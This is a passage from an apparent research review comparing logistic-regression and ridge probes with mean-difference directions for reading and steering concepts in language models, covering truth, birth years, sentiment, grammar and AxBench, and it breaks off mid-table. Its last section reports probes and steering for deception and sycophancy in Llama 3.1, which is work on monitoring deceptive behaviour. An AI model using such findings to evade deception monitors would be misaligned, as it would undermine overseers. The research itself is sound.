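| Cities, mean difference | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
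| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and negations, mean difference | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely text, mean difference | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Adding negated statements to the training data increased every score for both methods. One would expect this if the negations remove a feature like association from the direction.

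The effects are evidence that the model uses the information these directions carry. The directions came from statements about cities, without any TRUE or FALSE labels in the text, but they changed the model's answers about Spanish words. The answers shifted both toward TRUE and toward FALSE, as predicted. In the largest effect, the original LLaMA 13B went from an average 77% probability of TRUE on true statements to 92% for FALSE.

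But a score near 1 doesn't mean the edit was natural. In the original LLaMA 13B, Marks and Tegmark added the vector at each layer from 7 to 13. These additions accumulate, so by layer 13 an activation could have moved up to seven times the intended amount. This may be why some scores exceed 1. The accumulation affects both methods, so it doesn't explain why the mean difference did better.

### The logistic regression edit is shorter

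The length of the edit could explain part of that gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. If $\theta$ is the vector they add, this means

$$p(\mu^- + \theta) = p(\mu^+).$$

For the mass-mean probe, $\theta = \delta$ satisfies the condition. For logistic regression, let $\hat w$ be the probe's direction, with length 1, and let $\theta = c\,\hat w$. The two scores are equal when

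$$\hat w \cdot (\mu^- + c\,\hat w) = \hat w \cdot \mu^+,$$

which gives $c = \hat w \cdot \delta$. The edit and its length are therefore

$$\theta = (\hat w \cdot \delta)\,\hat w, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\,\lvert\cos\varphi\rvert,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference. The logistic regression edit is the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's direction. It can never be longer than the mean-difference edit, and it is shorter unless the two directions coincide. At 60 degrees it is half as long.

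Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Under the approximation that Tanyel and Ayvaz use for patching, the mean-difference edit changes the output by $\delta \cdot g$, and the logistic regression edit changes it by $(\hat w \cdot \delta)(\hat w \cdot g)$. If $g$ is parallel to $\delta$, the logistic regression edit has $\cos^2\varphi$ times the effect of the mean-difference edit. One factor of $\cos\varphi$ arises because the logistic regression edit is shorter, and the other because it points in a different direction from $g$.

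In Llama 2 13B, the ratio of the scores is 0.13/0.77, or about 0.17, which would correspond to a cosine of 0.41. Under these assumptions, a logistic regression edit of the same length as the mean difference would have scored about 0.32 instead of 0.13. This is only an illustration, since the model may not use the mean-difference direction and its response is not linear.

The shorter edit can also hide an advantage of logistic regression. In the two-coordinate example, with activation $(x_1, x_2) = (z + n,\ n)$, the mean difference is $(2, 0)$ and the logistic regression edit is $(1, -1)$. Their effects depend on what later layers compute:

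| What later layers compute | Mean difference | Logistic regression, as scaled | Logistic regression, same length as mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | 2 | −1 | −1.41 |

If the later layers cancel the other feature, as in the first row, the logistic regression edit works as well as the mean-difference edit despite being shorter, and it works better at equal length. The tilt therefore weakens the edit only if the model reads truth differently from the probe.

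A blog post by EleutherAI proves that the mean difference is the safer choice when nobody knows how the model reads the property. It extends the argument behind the equal-means theorem to show that any linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant guess must increase along the mean difference. For any other direction, some readout that beats a constant guess would decrease, as in the last row of the table. The proof compares edits of equal length, so its result does not depend on the logistic regression edit being shorter. But it guarantees only the sign of the effect, not its size, and it covers the worst case, while a real model may be closer to the first row.

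### Tests that control the strength of the edit

The difference in length between the two edits varies from case to case. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between the two directions for honesty averages 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model. At those angles, Marks and Tegmark's scaling would shorten the logistic regression edit by only 6% and 20%. The paper attributes the larger angle in the Qwen model to greater overlap between the classes, which makes logistic regression rotate its boundary. The angle may also depend on how strongly the researcher regularizes the probe, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found for linear regression in *Pretty Linear Liars*.

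Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, come close to a test at equal length. They compared directions at the strength where each caused the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences. Their directions have the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

which runs from a probe corrected for the covariance, when $\lambda$ is small, to the plain mean difference, when $\lambda$ is very large. They fitted the directions to true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one.

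The best probe had 21% of the mean difference's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, 25% in Qwen3.5 9B and 64% in Gemma 3 12B. It was an excellent classifier, ranking a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time. Its cosine similarity with the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, so Marks and Tegmark's scaling would have shortened it by more than half.

Sadeghi and Becker instead let the probe's edit be about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean difference's, because the probe's edit disturbed unrelated text less. If effects grow in proportion to length, the mean difference would have had an even larger advantage with edits of equal length. Its advantage for truth therefore doesn't come only from its longer edit.

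The main experiment put an instruction before the question when steering but not when fitting the directions. When Sadeghi and Becker dropped the instruction, the result reversed only in Gemma, where the probe's relative effect was 130%, compared with 29% in Llama and 19% in Qwen. It reversed mostly because the mean difference's own effect in Gemma fell by about two thirds. Sadeghi and Becker computed their probe from a formula rather than training it by logistic regression, and they fitted and tested the directions on questions from the same dataset.

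### Directions from likely text

A direction can also change the model's answers without being a good probe for truth. In the first version's Llama 2 13B experiment, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.68 on the false-to-true switch, not far below the 0.77 for cities. It scored higher than the logistic regression direction trained on cities in all four columns of the table. Yet probes trained on likely text don't classify true and false statements accurately, and Marks and Tegmark find it puzzling that the intervention works so well.

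The choice of test statements may explain part of the effect of adding the direction for likely text. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish translations, so a model could use high probability as a cue for TRUE. Adding the direction would then work even if it were unrelated to truth in general. Alternatively, the directions for likely text and for truth may overlap, so that adding one also adds some of the other.

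Negated translations could help distinguish these explanations, because the true ones are usually less probable than the false ones. Making a negated statement look more probable should push the answer towards FALSE if the model uses probability as a cue correctly for each kind of statement, but towards TRUE if the two directions simply overlap.

Logistic regression directions trained on the same likely text had almost no effect, scoring between 0.01 and 0.10. This fits the argument about length and tilt, since likely and unlikely passages differ in many ways unrelated to how expected the last token is. But it also makes the mean difference's success harder to interpret, because a direction that averages over many features may work because of just one of them, which is not necessarily the labeled one.

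### How far the result reaches

The experiments show that Llama 2 13B's TRUE and FALSE answers depend on information that the mean difference carries. They also show that two directions can classify statements about equally well while one affects the answers several times as much as the other. They don't show that logistic regression generally finds directions with little effect, because in the 70B model its direction affected the answers almost as much as the mean difference did. Since all the statements were uncontroversial, the experiments can't distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being widely believed.

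Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found causal effects in the same model family with a different measure. They gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and OLMo 7B a premise followed by a hypothesis. Moving the premise's activation along a truth direction changed the position of the hypothesis's activation along that direction, which suggests that the models use this information when they relate one sentence to another. However, the measured outcome was a probe's score, so it doesn't show that the models' answers changed. The probes' scores also changed in response to premises that should have been irrelevant, such as unrelated sentences.

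*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) casts doubt on a single truth direction that holds across subjects. In its tests on 16 models, common probes, including mass-mean ones, did not give a reliable direction that transferred between datasets. The tests included statements that a model could not know to be true or false, such as claims about invented cities, and a mass-mean probe confidently classified many of them as one or the other. Truth and falsehood were also not symmetric in the activations, whereas adding and subtracting the same vector treats them as symmetric.

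*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a variant of INLP to separate domain-specific truth directions from one shared by all domains. On average, interventions had a small positive effect along the domain-specific directions (+0.05) and a negative effect along the shared direction (−0.07), even though the shared direction predicted truth across domains. Marks and Tegmark's direction did transfer from cities to Spanish words, but in both of those datasets the true statements are also the probable ones.

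## Birth years in Llama 2, with probes that decode and do not steer

In Marks and Tegmark's drawing, the logistic regression direction tilts away from the truth direction because it also cancels another feature. Brain-imaging researchers had described the same tilt ten years earlier. They often train classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

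### Weights that cancel noise

Their simplest example has the same form as the earlier activation $(z + n,\ n)$. One measurement channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$, which are equal in size although only one channel contains the signal.

A noise channel can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and within each class the covariance is

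$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second channel has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. The best linear classifier multiplies the mean difference $(3, 0)$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives a direction proportional to $(1, 2)$. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

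Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and the vector that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel a *pattern*. To turn the filter $w$ of a single probe into a pattern $a$, they multiply it by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w.$$

The pattern is the covariance of each channel with the probe's output. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error, $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, so its pattern is $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. When $y$ is a two-class label, that covariance points along the difference between the class means. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies this distinction between weights and pattern to concept directions in neural networks.

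Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of an unregularized logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large squared weights raised this to 0.76, while patterns computed from the classifiers' weights reached at least 0.96. They concluded that regularization doesn't make weights safe to interpret.

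A pattern still only shows where a signal is present. In the three-coordinate example at the start, it would include both $h_1$ and $h_2$, although the model uses only $h_1$. Researchers usually can't edit brain activity to check which signals are used, but they can edit a language model's activations.

### How a tiny variance makes a large weight

Emneby and colleagues did this for probes that predict numbers. They also describe another way a probe's direction can be wrong, even when there is no noise for the probe to cancel. They compare ordinary least squares (OLS) with *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

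Their derivation uses principal components, perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. For one component, let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ and $f_j$ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each component, which is to minimise

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

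The derivative is zero when $\sum_j z_j(w z_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Solving for $w$ and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_j z_j f_j}{\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and $\sigma^2$ is its variance.

OLS has no penalty, so it divides the covariance by the variance alone. Even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically of size $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the component's variance $\sigma^2$ gives an OLS weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks.

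The table shows this calculation for three components. It uses the settings of the Llama experiment described below, with 8,000 examples, a target variance of 1, and a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, so $\lambda/n = 1.25$. The useful component is hypothetical and has a correlation of 0.5 with the target. The other two have only the covariance with the target expected by chance.

| Component | Variance | Covariance | OLS weight | Ridge weight |
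|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, low variance | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |
| Unrelated, high variance | 25,570 | 1.79 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

OLS gives the low-variance component more than four times the weight of the useful one, so patching along the direction formed by these two components changes the useful coordinate by only 5% of the difference between the two inputs. With a thousand such low-variance components instead of one, the change falls to 0.005%, and patching has essentially no effect.

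As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and the high-variance component gets too much weight because, by chance alone, its covariance is larger than the useful component's. Haufe and colleagues note a similar problem in brain recordings, where a strong artefact slightly correlated with the target can dominate the covariance pattern. A moderate penalty avoids both problems because it shrinks the weights of components with variances far below $\lambda/n$ and barely changes the OLS weights of components with variances far above it.

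Decoding accuracy gives little warning of this. On the data used for fitting, adding a component to an OLS probe lowers the mean squared error by

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}^2}{\sigma^2} = \rho^2 \sigma_f^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the component's correlation with the target. The variance cancels, so a component that hardly varies can help the probe as much as one that varies a lot. But patching swaps values that actually occur, so patching the low-variance component hardly changes the activation.

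### A small transformer that tracks hidden states

Emneby and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Its training data came from a *hidden Markov process*, which moves at random between three hidden states and produces the letter A, B or C at each step. An observer sees only the letters, but can use them to work out how probable each hidden state is. These three probabilities are called the *belief state*. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after the letter $x$ it becomes

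$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another while producing $x$. The denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so all possible beliefs fit inside a triangle. The beliefs that this process produces form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to recover the fractal from the network's 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure. They did not edit the activations to check whether the network uses the directions the regression found.

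The network must use the belief state in some form, since the correct probabilities for the next letter depend on it. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the final activations for every sequence of one to eight letters. They then edited the activations as little as possible to make the probe output a chosen belief, and compared the network's next-letter probabilities with the correct ones for that belief. They call the mean squared difference the *intervention loss*.

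The OLS probe decoded the belief with a mean squared error of 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for the ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss. But steering with the OLS probe had almost no effect. Its intervention loss was 0.214, while the ridge probe's was 0.0020, close to the 0.0019 of a subspace learned by DAS, the method that searches for the patch with the intended effect. The plane that the OLS probe reads was almost perpendicular to the DAS plane, at 89.8 degrees, while the ridge probe's plane was at 28.9 degrees. (Each figure is the larger of the two angles needed to compare planes.)

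Chance covariance can't explain this failure, because the data include every possible sequence of these lengths. The OLS probe also predicted the belief well on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049 for ridge, but it still did not steer the network. The low-variance directions therefore carry real information about the belief, but the network hardly uses that information. Emneby and colleagues leave open where it comes from.

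A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 91.5% of the OLS probe's *mass*, its total squared weight. This looks like a numerical artefact, because the normalization before the output matrix subtracts the average of the coordinates, which should leave one direction with no variation. The measured variance may be only rounding error. But the seven components with the most mass hold over 99.9% of it, and DAS found no effective direction among them. Each component's weight is computed separately, so removing the suspicious direction would still leave nearly all of the probe's remaining mass on inert components.

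### From the small model to Llama 2

Emneby and colleagues chose birth years because earlier work had already found usable directions for them in language models. Without such a direction in the model, a probe might fail to steer it because there was nothing to steer with. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 for facts such as Karl Popper's birth year. They looked for directions with *partial least squares*, a regression method that picks directions by their covariance with the target. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions explained 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave.

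They then moved the activations along each direction separately. The model's answer for Popper's birth year shifted from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and other years. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the strength of the edit correlated with the year in the answer (average rank correlation 0.84). The same edits also changed answers about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, so they were not specific to birth years. Some of that overlap is reasonable, because people born later usually die later.

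In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), fixing the value of a single neuron in Llama 2 7B changed the decade the model predicted for the release of a song, a film and a book.

Emneby and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and the data that Heinzerling and Inui took from Wikidata. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gave the decade. Their probes predicted the person's true birth year from the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, which they chose because interventions worked best there.

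For the intervention, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's. They then averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between this number and the second person's true decade. The table uses the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention loss.

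| Direction | Probe's squared error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The OLS probe explains 93% of the variance in birth years on these prompts, but patching along its direction gives the same intervention loss as no intervention at all. The DAS direction explains only 31% of the variance, yet patching along it has the largest effect. The ridge probe lies much closer to the DAS direction than the OLS probe does, although its weights were fit only to activations and birth years, and the model's outputs were used only to choose its penalty.

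Much of the OLS direction's failure comes from how small its edits are. The activations of two random people typically differ by about 0.2 along the OLS direction, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction and 4.1 along the DAS direction. An OLS edit as long as a typical DAS edit would be about 28 standard deviations long. The result shows that OLS edits of realistic size have no effect. Emneby and colleagues deliberately avoided unrealistic ones because of the misleading patches Makelov and colleagues had found.

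The OLS direction might still have combined some useful components with many useless ones. To check, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the space spanned by the 100 components with the most OLS mass, which hold 34.8% of the total. They found no direction there with a noticeable effect. The search didn't cover the other 65%, which is spread over thousands of components.

Chance covariance is a more plausible explanation here than in the small transformer. Emneby and colleagues found the principal components on half the prompts and measured their covariance with birth year on the other half. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 fell outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance, so a small minority seem to carry real information about birth year.

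### What the Llama numbers leave open

Ordinary testing on new data would have shown that the OLS probe in Llama was overfit. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the prompts, its squared error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Overfitting is unsurprising with about two prompts per dimension, and few researchers would use an unregularized probe under these conditions. But the OLS probe still explained about 62% of the variance on new prompts, so birth year counts as decodable along a direction that does not steer.

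The ridge and DAS directions also give only partial control. If the unedited model predicted the right decade for every person, shifting each prediction 28% of the way towards the second person's decade would be enough to cut the loss from 13.7 to 7.1, and a 32% shift would cut it to 6.4. An edit that made the model predict the average decade for everyone would also halve the loss, because the difference between two random people's decades has twice the variance of one person's decade.

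That second explanation seems less likely, since the edit inserts a value that predicts the second person's birth year fairly well. But the loss alone can't exclude it. Emneby and colleagues do not report the effect of swapping the whole activation, which would show how much the model's answer depends on this layer and token.

DAS is also an imperfect standard for comparison because it can find directions that work through pathways the model does not normally use, as the experiments on GPT-2 showed. The ridge direction is close to the DAS direction, which is some evidence that this did not happen here, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

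### Between the corrected and the plain mean difference

The birth-year result also bears on the contest between probes and mean differences for yes-or-no properties. Let a share $\pi$ of the examples belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means. The covariance of the activations with the label is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta$, and the overall covariance matrix is

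$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the classes. Ridge regression on the labels therefore gives

$$w = \pi(1-\pi)\left(\Sigma_h + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}\delta \;\propto\; \left(\Sigma_W + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}\delta.$$

The last step holds because the extra term $\delta\delta^\top$ changes only the length of $w$. To see this, write $M = \Sigma_W + (\lambda/n)I$ and $c = \pi(1-\pi)$. Then

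$$(M + c\,\delta\delta^\top)\,M^{-1}\delta = (1 + c\,\delta^\top M^{-1}\delta)\,\delta,$$

and the factor in brackets on the right is just a number.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of directions, which runs from the covariance-corrected mean difference at zero penalty to the plain mean difference at an infinite penalty. An unregularized probe can fail to steer while the mean difference from the same data succeeds, because only the probe divides by the small variances.

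For birth years, an intermediate penalty worked best. As Emneby and colleagues increased the penalty, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction and then away again, while the intervention loss fell and then rose. The covariance direction, which is the infinite-penalty limit and corresponds to the plain mean difference, was therefore not the best one. This may be because of high-variance components. The largest component in Llama has a variance of 25,570, and the best ridge direction puts little weight on it. In the table of three components, one with this variance outweighed the useful component at an infinite penalty through chance covariance alone.

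For two-class labels, Sadeghi and Becker measured the penalty in multiples of the average within-class variance per dimension (their penalty is already divided by $n$). The best probes had penalties of about 1 to 3 times this variance, while the directions that steered best had penalties of 10 to 316 times. The steering gain over the plain mean difference was often small or unreliable, and for truth it was at most 9.6%. For the sentiment of reviews, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference, but when the probe and the intervention used the same text, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and fell to 31% in the third.

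A good penalty for one model may be a poor one for another. In Llama 2 7B, the largest component alone raises the average variance per dimension to at least 6.2. The best value of $\lambda/n$ was 1.25, at most a fifth of that average. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments, every penalty that steered best was at least ten times the average variance. One very large component can distort the average, so penalties measured relative to it probably aren't comparable between the two studies.

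Researchers usually choose the penalty by prediction accuracy instead. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for logistic probes that they also use for steering. Their probes were 7 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference, averaged over six models, six datasets and all layers. But Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that this method will tend to pick a penalty that is too small for steering. In the small transformer, it would choose OLS over the ridge probe that steers. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the output, which requires an intervention experiment and a known correct result for each edit.

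The evidence from language models comes from a single model and a single property, and the penalty was chosen on the same prompts used to measure its effect. The derivation covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. It also explains only why an unregularized probe can go wrong, and does not imply that the model uses high-variance directions. If a model stored a property along a low-variance direction, the ridge probe could miss it.

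## Probe directions and mean differences on other concepts

For truth in Llama 2 13B, the mean difference changed the model's answers far more than a logistic regression direction did, and for birth years an unregularized probe had no effect. Results on other concepts are mixed. The mean difference usually steers better than an ordinary probe, but on grammatical tasks a probe did better when researchers chose its regularization penalty based on the probe's effect on the output. Several of the comparisons also used edits of different lengths for the two directions.

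### Sentiment: two directions that nearly coincide

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted directions to activations at the adjective in templated film reviews. Only the adjective and a verb varied between reviews ("incredible" and "enjoyed", or "horrible" and "hated"). In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the logistic regression direction and the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.991, an angle of less than 8 degrees.

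They then patched each direction in Pythia 1.4B, using the value from a review with the opposite sentiment. The table shows how far this shifted the gap between the scores of the positive and negative answers, and how often it flipped the prediction. The Treebank columns are for phrases from real reviews.

| Direction | Templates, shift | Templates, flipped | Treebank, shift | Treebank, flipped |
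|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The mean difference does better on two measures and logistic regression on the other two, always by less than 5 points. If the two methods' directions are as close in Pythia as in GPT-2, similar results are expected, and the experiment can't show which method is better. The directions are probably close because the reviews are built from templates. A probe's direction departs from the mean difference to cancel other features that vary within a class, and these reviews have few such features.

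Probe directions and mean differences may not agree on ordinary text. In some of Sadeghi and Becker's tests on real reviews, a direction between the two steered better than the mean difference. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also questions whether a single direction can fully capture sentiment.

### Grammar: a penalized probe does better

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared directions on 29 grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task pairs sentences that differ in one feature and take different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" takes "is", and "The authors near the senators" takes "are". The researchers fitted directions to 400 sentences at every layer and word position, then patched activations along each direction between the two sentences in new pairs.

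Arora and colleagues scored each patch by the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied the odds of the other sentence's next word. They took the best word position in each layer and averaged over layers. The logistic probe beat the mean difference at all nine model sizes. In the largest model, the probe scored 3.42 and the mean difference 2.91, which correspond to multiplying the odds by about 31 and 18. In the 31-million-parameter model, the probe did at least as well as the mean difference on all 29 tasks. The probe also scored higher at every size after they subtracted each direction's effect on a control task, where the two next words were arbitrary ("dog" and "give").

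Longer edits can't explain why the probe's direction did better than the mean difference. On average, patching along the probe's direction moves the activation as far as Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression edit would, so the probe's edit was no longer than the mean difference's and probably shorter.

The penalty on the probe's weights accounted for much of the difference. The table gives scores for the three models on which Arora and colleagues tried a range of penalties on the squared weights. The probe scores come from a separate set of validation sentences.

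| Direction | 14M | 31M | 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, no penalty | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Probe, best penalty | 1.18 | 2.26 | 2.70 |
| Probe, largest penalty tried | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 | 1.80 | 2.12 |

Without a penalty, the probe falls below the mean difference in all three models, though only barely in the second. With a very large penalty it should approach the mean difference, as ridge regression does. When the weights are close to zero, the probe gives every example a probability of about ½, and for $n$ examples split equally between the classes, the direction in which training pushes the weights is

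$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) h_i = \frac{n}{4}\,\delta,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or 0 and $\delta$ is the mean difference. A large penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so they stay nearly parallel to $\delta$. The scores in the smallest model fit this, since the most heavily penalized probe there scores 1.05 and the mean difference 1.04. The best direction again lies between the unregularized probe and the mean difference, as it did for birth years.

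Linear discriminant analysis, which has no penalty, did much worse than either. It scored between 0.08 and 0.37 depending on the model, while random directions scored up to 0.05. With 400 sentences and up to 4,096 dimensions, it had the same problem that made the unregularized birth-year probe inert.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe. Arora and colleagues chose the probe's penalty by its effect on the model's output, and for the larger models they reported the better of two probes, while the mean difference has no setting to tune. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether a logistic direction can steer as well as the mean difference, but not of how a probe tuned only for accuracy would steer. The probe's effects look less suspect than those of DAS. In the 31-million-parameter model, DAS scored 5.82, more than twice the 2.44 from swapping the whole activation, while the probe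 scored 2.22.

### AxBench: equal detection, unequal steering

CausalGym did not report how well its directions classify. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored its directions on both detection and steering, for 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features.

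Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model. The detection score is how often a direction ranks a text with the concept above one without it (0.5 is chance). The steering test added a multiple of the direction to Gemma's activations while it answered unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

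| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the logistic probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering and leads in all four combinations of model and layer. The probe steers no better than the first principal component, which is found without negative examples and is much worse at detecting concepts.

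Edit length is a smaller concern here than in most comparisons, because Wu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and chose the best of 14 strengths separately for each method and concept. They chose it using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The comparison may still be biased against the probe, because they set the strengths as multiples of the activations' largest component along the direction in the detection data. If activations vary little along the probe's direction, even its strongest edit could be too short.

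The probe's training may explain more of the gap. Wu and colleagues give its loss as plain cross-entropy with no penalty on the weights, and CausalGym's results suggest that such a probe would steer worse than the mean difference. The training texts may also have contributed, because different models wrote the positive and negative examples and a probe could separate them partly by style. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so superficial cues were evidently available, although the test set also contained difficult negatives written by GPT-4o mini.

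Both directions steer badly in absolute terms. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It scored 0.543 on steering, with almost the same detection score as the other two. A single direction can therefore detect and steer well, but training for detection alone does not produce one.

The sparse autoencoder results are similar. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best classified the training texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled features with a different supervised method, and those features came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. So how researchers choose a direction from a set can matter as much as the kind of direction. In image models, *SwordBench* (2026) finds that methods like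 the mean difference often steer better on simple data despite worse detection, while logistic regression does well on messier real-world data.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the methods on three concepts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: deception, whether a conversation has high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. Its logistic probes had a penalty on the squared weights, with the strength fixed at a value from earlier work.

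They fitted the mean difference and one logistic probe to activations averaged over the relevant tokens. A second logistic probe learned which tokens to weight most. The main tests used data unlike the training data. Of the directions they steered with, the first logistic probe was best at detecting deception (0.722, against 0.679 for the mean difference) and high stakes (0.774 against 0.737).

In the steering test, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present. The researchers edited the model's activations on the transcript and scored the change with Marks and Tegmark's normalized indirect effect, where 1 means a full switch. The table gives this effect at the standard strength and at twice that strength.

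| Test data | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, learned token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, sales and similar scenarios | 0.00, 0.05 | −0.05, −0.09 | 0.00, 0.01 |
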